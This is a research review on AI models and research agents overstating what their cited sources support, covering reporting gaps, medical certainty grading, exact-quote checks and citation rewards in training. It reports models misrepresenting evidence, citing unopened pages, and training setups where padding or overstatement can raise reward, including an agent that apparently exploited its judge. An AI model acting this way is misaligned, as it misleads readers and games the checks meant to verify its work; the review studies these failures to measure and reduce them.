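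Closely related work seems to cause much of the hedging. Zyskind had each system answer the same open question twice, once with four supplied papers and once with the closest of them replaced by a paper that shared only the topic. With the replacement, hedging fell from 61% to 33% of answers, and from 70% to 18% for Astra, while the forced judgments changed little. Removing a paper from the list didn't always remove its influence, because some systems remembered it from training. When the systems were given only topical papers, 81% of answers that named the missing paper were hedged, compared with 17% of the others.

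### Larger gaps in more capable models

Zyskind also gave 22 old and new models the same papers for 120 questions. More capable models, as ranked by a public index of benchmark scores, judged the questions more accurately (rank correlation 0.65) but had larger reporting gaps (rank correlation 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.94).

Part of the second correlation follows from how the gap is calculated. A weak model that wrongly judges open questions to be studied has a low Pr(*J* = no), so its gap is small or even negative however it words its answers. This can't explain the whole correlation, because the share of plainly open answers also fell as capability rose (−0.75 on the accepted-paper questions). Among the 16 current models alone, the correlation with the gap was weaker, at 0.59 (interval 0.07 to 0.89). More capable models seem to hedge more on open questions, but the strength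 of the relationship is uncertain.

Stronger models also remember more papers, which might have explained the pattern, but the correlation hardly changed when Zyskind adjusted for this.

### Rebuilding the answer from the model's own checks

Zyskind's correction replaces the normal answer's wording with a fixed template. The template opens with the model's forced judgment, uses the model's own check of the closest paper to explain what that paper leaves unanswered, and then presents the other cited papers as related work. With Astra's original search results, the share of answers that plainly presented the question as open rose from 8% to 95%. Across all six systems reading the same papers, it rose from 52% to 92%.

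These scores are close to guaranteed, because the template prints the model's judgment whether it is right or wrong. With shared papers, Opus judged 85% of the open questions unstudied and Fable 82%, and exactly those shares of their rebuilt answers presented the question as open. A more informative test used 30 studied and 30 open questions, so a template that made everything sound new would have failed on the studied ones. The share of answers that plainly gave the true status rose from 47% to 88% for Astra and from 68% to 95% for Sonnet.

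Asking the model to put its judgment first helped much less. Its opening sentence matched the forced judgment 91% of the time, but the descriptions of earlier work that followed still made the question sound partly answered. The share of answers that plainly left the question open rose only from 52% to 63%.

Rewording the prompt worked almost as well as the template. Zyskind asked which published studies had addressed the research question and what they had found. On the 30 open questions, this raised the share of plainly open answers from 3% to 80% for Astra and from 47% to 90% for Sonnet. With the template, the shares were 83% and 93%. Asking "Is this research question novel?" had the opposite effect, with gaps of 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet. An auditor should therefore test several wordings before describing a gap as a property of the model.

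### How much of the hedging is reasonable

A search that finds nothing can't prove that no study exists, so it is reasonable to hedge. With shared papers, Astra's average probability that an earlier study existed was 25%. That is high enough to justify caution in an ordinary answer, but it still leads to a "no" in the forced answer, where the only alternative is "yes". Part of the gap therefore arises because only the ordinary answer allowed hedging.

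Doubt about missing studies can't fully explain this, however. In 210 cases the system put the probability of an earlier study at 10% or less, yet in 127 of them its normal answer suggested that earlier work had answered some or all of the question. The systems did this selectively, implying earlier study in 19% of answers to plausible questions but only 1% of answers to nonsensical questions that Zyskind made by combining real terms.

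The labels are another weakness. Both coders were AI models from the two companies whose systems were tested, and no human checked their labels. They agreed on 87% of answers overall but on only 78% for accepted-paper questions with supplied papers. Astra's 90-point gap is large enough to remain even if many labels were wrong, but the 22-point gaps for Luna and Sonnet are less certain. Astra also graded the papers, including those that its own answers had overstated. Leaving out Astra's answers made little difference on the accepted-paper questions, where the other systems rejected 25 of their 28 wrong claims.

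AI models also played the researchers reading the answers. They advised pursuing the project while explaining what it adds to earlier work after 84% of the answers that weren't plainly open, compared with 23% of the open ones. But this advice suits almost any project, and only one of 240 answers led a reader to recommend dropping the idea. Rebuilding the answers lowered the overall rate of this advice from 70% to 39% with one pair of AI readers, but only from 52% to 49% with another. The study is much stronger evidence that the systems describe earlier work inaccurately than that their descriptions would discourage researchers.

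### Recognition depends on the question

The high recognition rates in Zyskind's study may not extend to other limits. The models had to judge something fairly concrete, whether a paper tested the same task on the same kind of data, and most of the questions concern machine learning, which these models know well.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, tested whether models recognise finer differences. Their benchmark, ForceBench, pairs a cited passage with two claims, one that the passage justifies and one that is slightly too strong. For example, one passage says that men "may have been" more susceptible to a historical plague, and the stronger claim says that they were. In other pairs, the stronger claim replaces a range with a single number, extends a finding about children to all patients, or presents a dated statement as current. Two annotators reviewed every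 pair, and the main test used 198 of them.

Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each claim separately. A model failed on a pair if it scored the stronger claim at least as high as the justified one. The models failed on 47.2% of pairs when asked in general terms whether the passage supported the claim, and on 24.5% when asked whether the claim was stronger than the passage warranted. They failed on 50.9% when given a prompt with irrelevant criteria, so longer instructions alone don't explain the improvement. Ties count as failures, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the model preferred the stronger claim. Wang and colleagues chose passages that are easy to overstate, so the rates don't estimate how often models miss overstatement in ordinary text.

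A model may therefore appear unable to recognise a source's limits simply because the auditor asked only whether the source supports the claim. The auditor has to ask directly whether the source supports a claim as strong as the one made.

Finding a limit unaided is even harder. In *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025), the best model, GPT-4o, identified only about half of the limitations in AI papers that people considered very obvious. Retrieval raised human ratings of its comments' soundness from 2.84 to 3.97 out of 5. GPT-4o is now an old model, and it was asked to criticise papers rather than cite them in answers.

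Belem and colleagues unintentionally compared a model's ability to recognise a source's limits with its ability to state them. They used gpt-5.4-mini to judge which of two texts was more certain. When the same model rewrote scientific findings as news, it changed the certainty of 39.5% of them. Seeing both versions side by side presumably makes the change easier to notice.

### Graded certainty in medical evidence

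Medicine is a good setting for such tests because reviewers often grade their evidence explicitly. Under the GRADE system, they rate the certainty of a conclusion as high, moderate, low or very low. Few studies have tested whether AI models reflect these grades in their answers, and most related work measures either whether models recognise a source's limits or whether they state them, not both.

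Evidence on whether models state a source's limits is mixed. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports. Among the largest models they tested, GPT-5.4 made 16.2% of the sentences more certain, Claude Opus 4.7 17.4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 15.5%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini made only about 3% of the sentences less certain, and Opus 10%. However, the sentences were observations about individual patients, not graded conclusions about treatments.

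*Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* comes closer to testing this. It compared GPT-5's answers with four European guidelines on colorectal endoscopy, which grade the strength of each recommendation and the quality of the evidence. The answers followed the guidelines closely whether the evidence was good or poor. The wording of the answers matched these grades better when the prompt told GPT-5 to match them, which suggests that the model could use the grades but didn't reliably do so unprompted.

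Results for summaries of Cochrane reviews are more favourable. Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025), in *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries*, had GPT-4 rewrite 275 abstracts of cancer reviews for the public. They classified each conclusion as conclusive, inconclusive or unclear, and the classifications did not change after rewriting. But the categories are so coarse that a summary could move from "very low certainty" to "probably works, but more research is needed" and still be classed as inconclusive. The rewritten summaries also scored higher than the published ones on a measure of confident, authoritative language based on word counts, with medians of 67 to 80 compared with 50.

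Human authors also omit limits. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, compared 18 published summaries with 18 that GPT-4o wrote from the same reviews' abstracts. Two of the study's co-authors, both members of a Cochrane editorial group, assessed the summaries without knowing who had written each one. They judged that the summaries described the limits of the evidence sufficiently in 64% of assessments for GPT-4o and 36% for the human authors. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, using Cochrane's own guidance on such summaries, so the result doesn't show what a patient would get from a casual request.

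Recognition was less reliable in a similar task. In *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness*, Mijatović, Ursić and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o definitions of the same three categories and 213 recent summaries. GPT-4o matched the experts' classification 74.2% of the time (kappa 0.57). Taken together with GPT-4's unchanged classifications, this result reverses Zyskind's pattern. The models and documents differ, but the results are consistent with a model being able to copy "more research is needed" into a summary without being able to classify what the phrase implies.

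Models have more difficulty when they have to work out the certainty themselves. Polzak and colleagues gave models the studies behind Cochrane conclusions and found that accuracy was lower when the evidence was less certain. The pattern persisted when a longer prompt told the models to summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence. Here the models seem to fail to recognise the evidence's limits, so if they used a template to state their own judgment, they would only repeat the error more clearly.

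A model's internal activity might contain information about the strength of evidence, even when its answers don't express that information. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked open-weight models to grade the evidence behind short medical claims. Their median accuracy was 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four grades. A simple classifier using the models' activations reached 47.1%.

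The accuracy figures exaggerate what looks like another reporting gap. In the test set, 1,501 of the 3,093 claims were graded "low", so always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%, slightly more than the classifier. The classifier ranked claims by strength better than chance, with a correlation of about 0.34, while the stated grades had almost none. But Tayebi Arasteh found that the information the classifier used came largely from the claims' wording and didn't transfer to other grading systems. Most of the reference grades came from automated estimates of bias in single trials, and the models never saw the trials. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model recognises the limits of a source in front of it.

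Cochrane reviews would allow a paired test. An auditor could ask a model to grade the certainty of a review's conclusion and, in a separate session, to explain that conclusion to a patient. Specialists would then grade the certainty that the explanation conveys. Leaving the reviewers' grade in the text would test whether the model carries it over, while removing it and supplying the underlying studies would test whether the model can judge the evidence itself.

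## Reducing overreach with instructions, reading and training

Most users of a research agent can't retrain its model, but they can change its instructions and how much of each source it reads. Both changes reduce overreach, and they work best together. Developers can also train a model to cite better. It is less clear whether this reduces overreach, because the published training rewards are mostly for related skills, such as finding a relevant source.

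### Full documents and calibration instructions

Research agents often cite pages they haven't opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* counted how often this happened in 65 reports by each of two models. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). In about two-thirds of their reports, the models opened none of the documents they cited. Luna worked mainly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters (about 90 words). An extract that short can include a study's main finding but leave out who took part.

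To test whether reading the full text of sources would help, the researchers had both models answer 61 of the questions under four conditions. The model either searched the web as before or received the full text of every document its first report had cited, with web search switched off. The researchers ran each version with and without calibration instructions, which asked the model to match its claims to the evidence. The table shows the share of main conclusions with a SmoothScore of 3 or more, meaning that adding a caveat would not be enough to correct them.

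| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

For Luna, the instructions alone lowered the rate by 4 percentage points and the documents alone by 6, but the two together lowered it by 17. For Sonnet 5, the reductions were 17, 10 and 36 points. In both models, using both lowered the rate by more than the sum of the separate reductions. The researchers think this is because a model can follow an instruction to state limits only if it has the text that contains them. The modest effect of the documents alone fits Zyskind's finding that models leave out limits they can recognise.

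The experiment supplied documents that the model had already chosen, so it doesn't show how well an agent would do if told to open more pages. Reading everything also uses many tokens (words or word fragments). In a related test on the same benchmark, the cited documents came to about 117,000 tokens for Luna and 324,000 for Sonnet 5. All the grades came from the same GPT-5 judge, and a human annotator confirmed only 62% of its flags. That judge checks for missing limits, so reports that mention more limits will tend to score better whether or not readers find them more accurate. Blind human grading of the four conditions would help settle this.

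A model can also lower its overreach rate by saying less. That doesn't seem to have happened much here. With both changes, the reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals and contained about 10% fewer main conclusions. But these counts don't show whether each conclusion was as informative as before.

In one example, the question was how an AI system can learn new tasks without losing what it already knows. Sonnet or Luna's first version of the answer recommended protection that was "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". It scored 4 because the cited documents showed that freezing parts of the system also works. The later version listed freezing and softer methods side by side and scored 1. The researchers consider the central message unchanged, but only the first version recommended one approach over another. Dropping the recommendation was right here because the evidence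 didn't justify it, but a model that never recommended anything could score just as well.

### Exact quotes beside unsupported claims

Making the model put an exact quote beside each claim also requires no training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested this with 14 models and 222 clinical questions. A language model wrote the questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Every model received the same guideline sections and wrote two or three sentences, with a short quote after each claim.

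A program checked that each quote appeared in the cited section, allowing for formatting differences and words replaced by an ellipsis. A judging model was then given the question, the claim and its quotes, and assessed whether the quotes supported every point in the claim. On a sample of 70 claims, its verdicts matched those of two human annotators 91% and 89% of the time. The table shows six of the models.

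| Model | Claims with an exact quote | Fully supported by the quote | Fully supported, revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% |

The program can catch an invented quotation, such as the supporting sentences that GPT-5 made up for the wrong pages of legal opinions. But it compares the quote only with the source, so it can't detect a claim that goes further than the quote. For example, a model could overreach by writing "longer sleep improves concentration" while accurately quoting the hypothetical survey's finding that students "who had slept longer reported slightly better concentration". A quote can also leave out a limit on the finding. If the survey mentions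 exam week in a different sentence, a reader who sees only the quote may think the finding applies all year.

However, Opus 5's low score is mostly due to incomplete quotes. The judge found that the quotes didn't fully support 401 of its claims, in 347 cases because the quote lacked a detail in the claim. For example, Opus 5 advised telling a pregnant patient about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The quote covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. In the other 54 cases, the claim strengthened a recommendation, widened the population or presented an association as a cause.

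Those 54 claims are about 8% of all the claims for which Opus 5 gave an exact quote, and the equivalent rate for GPT-5.4 is about 5%. These rates measure overreach more closely than the 37.1% does, but still only roughly. Each claim received only one label, so an exaggerated claim that also had a missing detail may have been counted only under missing details. Another sentence in the section may also justify a claim that goes beyond its quote.

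The missing details were usually somewhere in the sections the model had read. Zhang and colleagues had the judging model search those sections for passages that would complete the support, and a program confirmed that the passages existed. Counting the claims for which it found such passages raised Opus 5's share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. No second judge checked whether the new passages supported the claims, so the true figure could be lower.

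Part of the problem is that Opus 5 puts a lot of information into a sentence. More than half of its quoted claims had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. Even among claims shorter than 25 words, the quotes fully supported 59% of Opus 5's and 81% of GPT-5.4's.

Changing one line of the prompt to request a passage that supports every point in the claim, rather than a short passage, improved support for most models. The average quote became about a quarter longer. Opus 5's rate rose by 17 points to 54.0%, but two repeat runs with the original prompt gave about 43%, so the real gain is probably nearer 13 points. Exact quotes are therefore most useful for making checking faster. Someone still has to compare each quote with its claim, but that takes less time than reading a whole guideline section.

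### What DR Tulu's citation reward pays for

Developers were training models to support their answers before deep research agents existed. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) learned from people's preferences between answers it had researched with a web browser. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick et al., 2022) describes a model trained with human ratings to back its answers with quotations. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang et al., 2024) describes a method that rewards correct answers and good citations separately.

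*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed formula for a more recent citation reward. The DR Tulu model, one of the seven systems graded with SmoothScore, has eight billion parameters and is built on Qwen3-8B. It first learned to imitate research sessions by GPT-5 and then went through reinforcement learning. In that second stage, its main reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model writes for each question and updates during training. A smaller reward covered citations.

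To calculate the citation reward, a judging model splits an answer into claims and compares each claim *c* with the extracts it cites:

- Recall, *r*(*c*), is 1 if the extracts fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partially support it and 0 if they don't support it. A claim without a citation gets 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does.
- Precision, *p*(*c*), is 1 if the extracts are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. A claim without a citation gets 1.
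- The claim's score is *f*(*c*) = 2 × *r*(*c*) × *p*(*c*) ÷ (*r*(*c*) + *p*(*c*)), or 0 if both parts are 0.
- Validity, *V*, is the share of cited identifiers that match an extract the agent retrieved. It is 0 if the answer cites nothing.

The reward combines the average claim score with validity:

citation reward = 0.6 × (average of *f*) + 0.4 × *V*

A partially supported claim earns half credit for recall (*r* = 0.5), but when *p* = 1 its *f* score is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67.

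Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and seven of them have full support. The table shows how the reward depends on the way the agent handles the other three. All the identifiers are valid.

| How the agent writes the other three claims | Score for each | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Overstates the source; the judge finds partial support | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Overstates the source; the judge misses it | 1 | 1.00 |
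| Makes the same strong claims without a citation | 0 | 0.82 |
| Reports the findings accurately | 1 | 1.00 |
| Writes only that "researchers have studied" the subject | 1 | 1.00 |

The citation reward is never higher for overreach than for an accurate claim. But the penalty is small. In an answer with ten claims, each partially supported claim lowers the reward by 0.02, and an agent could easily gain more than that from the rubrics. More than half of the criteria written for DR Tulu named something specific that the answer should contain. If a criterion requires the statement that sleep improves concentration, an overstated claim may satisfy it better than an accurate one.

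For a similar agent, *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the rubrics half the total reward weight and citation quality a fifth. If its citation term worked like DR Tulu's, one partially supported claim in ten would lower the reward by 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.004. Its questions have seven criteria on average, each scored from 0 to 4. If the criteria were weighted equally, one extra point on one of them would raise the reward by 0.5 × 1/7 × 1/4, or about 0.018, more than four times the loss from the citation.

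Rubrics can also discourage overreach. The instructions for DR Tulu's rubric writer include an example criterion that penalises answers for confusing correlation with causation. However, training discards a newly added criterion if all the sampled answers to a question score the same on it. If every answer made the same causal error, training would discard a new criterion against that error.

The citation judge reads the cited extracts instead of the full documents, so it can miss a limit stated elsewhere in a document, as Luna could when it relied on search extracts. It also judges each claim only against that claim's own citations, so it can't detect a conclusion that ignores contrary evidence cited elsewhere in the report.

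### How a stricter reward could encourage vagueness

Removing the credit for partial support would discourage overreach, but it would encourage vague sentences as well as accurate ones. In the ten-claim example, the penalty for three overstated claims would rise from 0.06 to 0.18. The judge will sometimes apply this heavier penalty to a sound claim, and it is less likely to reject a vague sentence than a precise one.

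Padding can have the same effect. Suppose the answer with three partially supported claims also included ten sentences that needed no citation. Each added sentence would score 1, raising the average claim score from 0.90 to 0.95 without correcting the three overstatements. The rubrics partly counter this because an empty answer meets few criteria. The outcome depends on the balance between the two rewards, so a developer who changes one should check its effect on both.

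### Better citations without a measure of claim strength

During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of scientific questions, rose from 65.3% to 90.5%, and its citation recall rose from 51.6% to 71.6%. The agent trained by Zhu and colleagues improved from 83.9% to 91.5% on precision and from 61.4% to 72.2% on recall.

It is unclear how much of this came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues split one training run at step 650 and continued both branches to step 1,300, one with the reward and one without. The average benchmark score was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. Because both branches had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, the test shows only that keeping it on longer didn't improve the average benchmark score. The test also didn't measure claim strength.

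SmoothScore measures claim strength, and on every benchmark at least 59% of DR Tulu's main conclusions scored 3 or more. The highest rate, 68%, was on a set of expert-written ScholarQA-CS2 questions closely related to the benchmark where the agent's citation precision exceeded 90%. Both results can hold because citation precision doesn't account for contrary evidence in other documents.

The SmoothScore results can't show whether training made DR Tulu's conclusions more or less accurate, because the study didn't score Qwen3-8B or the version of DR Tulu that had only imitated GPT-5.

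### The planting test for unfaithful citations

Khan and Bhuyan's research on unfaithful citations compares models before and after training, a comparison that is missing for DR Tulu. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against three search agents that other researchers had trained from it: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Training had rewarded all three agents for correct final answers, and had also rewarded R-Search for steps in its search. None of the rewards covered citations.

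The planting test checks whether a few copied words are enough to attract a citation:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from a sentence into a passage that the sentence didn't cite.
3. The model answers again, and a program checks whether the matching sentence now cites the altered passage.

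In one case, the original model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still available.

Some citations might move without any planted words, so the researchers subtract the rate in a control:

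planting effect = Pr(cites the passage | words planted) − Pr(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the test, the control rate is almost exactly zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original passages, and the model's settings make it repeat its original answer, in which the sentence cited something else.

The control is essential in another version, where the researchers planted words in a passage the answer already cited for a different sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited the passage 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen only passages it cited. With them, it cited the passage in 79–90% of cases, which would look like a very high rate of unfaithful citation if there were no control.

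The table shows the planting effect, in percentage points, in the main version. The first three datasets use Wikipedia and the fourth uses other web pages.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents reliably improved on the original model. The only statistically reliable change was that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth, where its rate was 3.0 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8).

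The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. On NQ and HAGRID, a fall of that size would have roughly halved the original rate of unfaithful citations, which was 14% to 15%. The study could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter.

The fixed passages were also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to search for themselves. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. The comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other training on search data. After the planting, the altered passage contains part of the answer, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. This could innocently explain some of the moved citations, but the researchers didn't check by hand how often it did.

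The planting test results are some evidence against the idea that rewarding correct answers automatically improves citations, though the test doesn't measure overreach. It seems reasonable to expect that a reward that ignores claim strength won't automatically reduce overreach either, but this is an argument by analogy. Many of the test questions have short factual answers, such as an actor's name, which leave little room for exaggeration. The results also don't apply to DR Tulu, whose reward did cover citations.

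Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding a penalty to the reward whenever a citation follows the planted words. This could make citations more faithful, but an agent that overstated the right passage would never incur the penalty.

### Training a model to find the author's source

In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to identify which paper an author had cited. The model reads a passage from a scientific article with the citation removed and searches an index of papers. It receives a reward of 1 if it selects the paper the author cited and 0 otherwise. Training raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 passages from articles published in 2025.

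This skill could reduce the number of irrelevant citations, but the model gets no practice in moderating claims during training because the wording of the passage is fixed. The reward also treats the author's choice as correct. In medicine, about 17% of human authors' citations don't properly support the statement, so a model could receive the full reward for reproducing an author's mistake. Choi and colleagues present the task as a first step, with a separate check of whether the source supports the claim.

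### How to isolate the effect of training on claim strength

DR Tulu would be a good model for a direct test, because Shao and colleagues released their models, data and code. Researchers could take the version trained only to imitate GPT-5 and train three copies of it further, on the same questions and for the same number of steps. The first copy would receive only the rubric reward, the second would also receive the existing citation reward, and the third would receive a reward for matching the strength of each claim to what its source supports. The version without this further training would serve as the control. Each training method would need several runs, since results can vary by chance.

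The researchers should first test whether the new reward can detect overreach. To check their rubrics, Zhu and colleagues replaced three to five facts, such as names and dates, in each of 750 reports. The rubrics scored the original above the altered version 93.9% of the time. The same method would suit a test for overreach, in which the researchers would change "is associated with" to "causes", or "first-year students" to "people". Training with the reward would be pointless if it often scored the altered version higher.

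After training, all four versions should answer the same questions from identical documents, so that differences in searching can't affect the results. A second test that lets each version search freely would show whether any improvement persists in normal use. People should grade a sample of answers without knowing which version wrote each one, and any automatic judge should be a different model from the one used in training. In one of Shao and colleagues' comparisons, the run with the higher training reward did much worse on the benchmarks. They suspect the agent may have learned to exploit the judge.

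The test also has to be large enough. With 400 conclusions from each version, about as many as SmoothScore used for its largest benchmark, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreach from 60% to 50%. This assumes the conclusions are independent, but conclusions from the same report often share faults, so researchers would probably need more.

A lower overreach rate alone would not show that training had worked, because a model can also lower its rate by hedging everything or citing less. Suppose the researchers give each version of the model ten studies and ask what each study found. Five are sound randomised trials that justify a causal claim, and five are surveys that found only a correlation.

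| What the model does | Claims too strong | Claims too weak | Findings reported with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "improves" for every study | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Writes "is associated with" for every study | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Reports only the trials | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Matches its wording to each study | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The last three models all have an overreach rate of zero, but only the last gives readers what they need. The evaluation should therefore include sources that justify strong claims and count how often the model claims less than those sources support. It should also count the findings that the model reports with a citation, because a rate based only on cited claims would miss the findings it left out.
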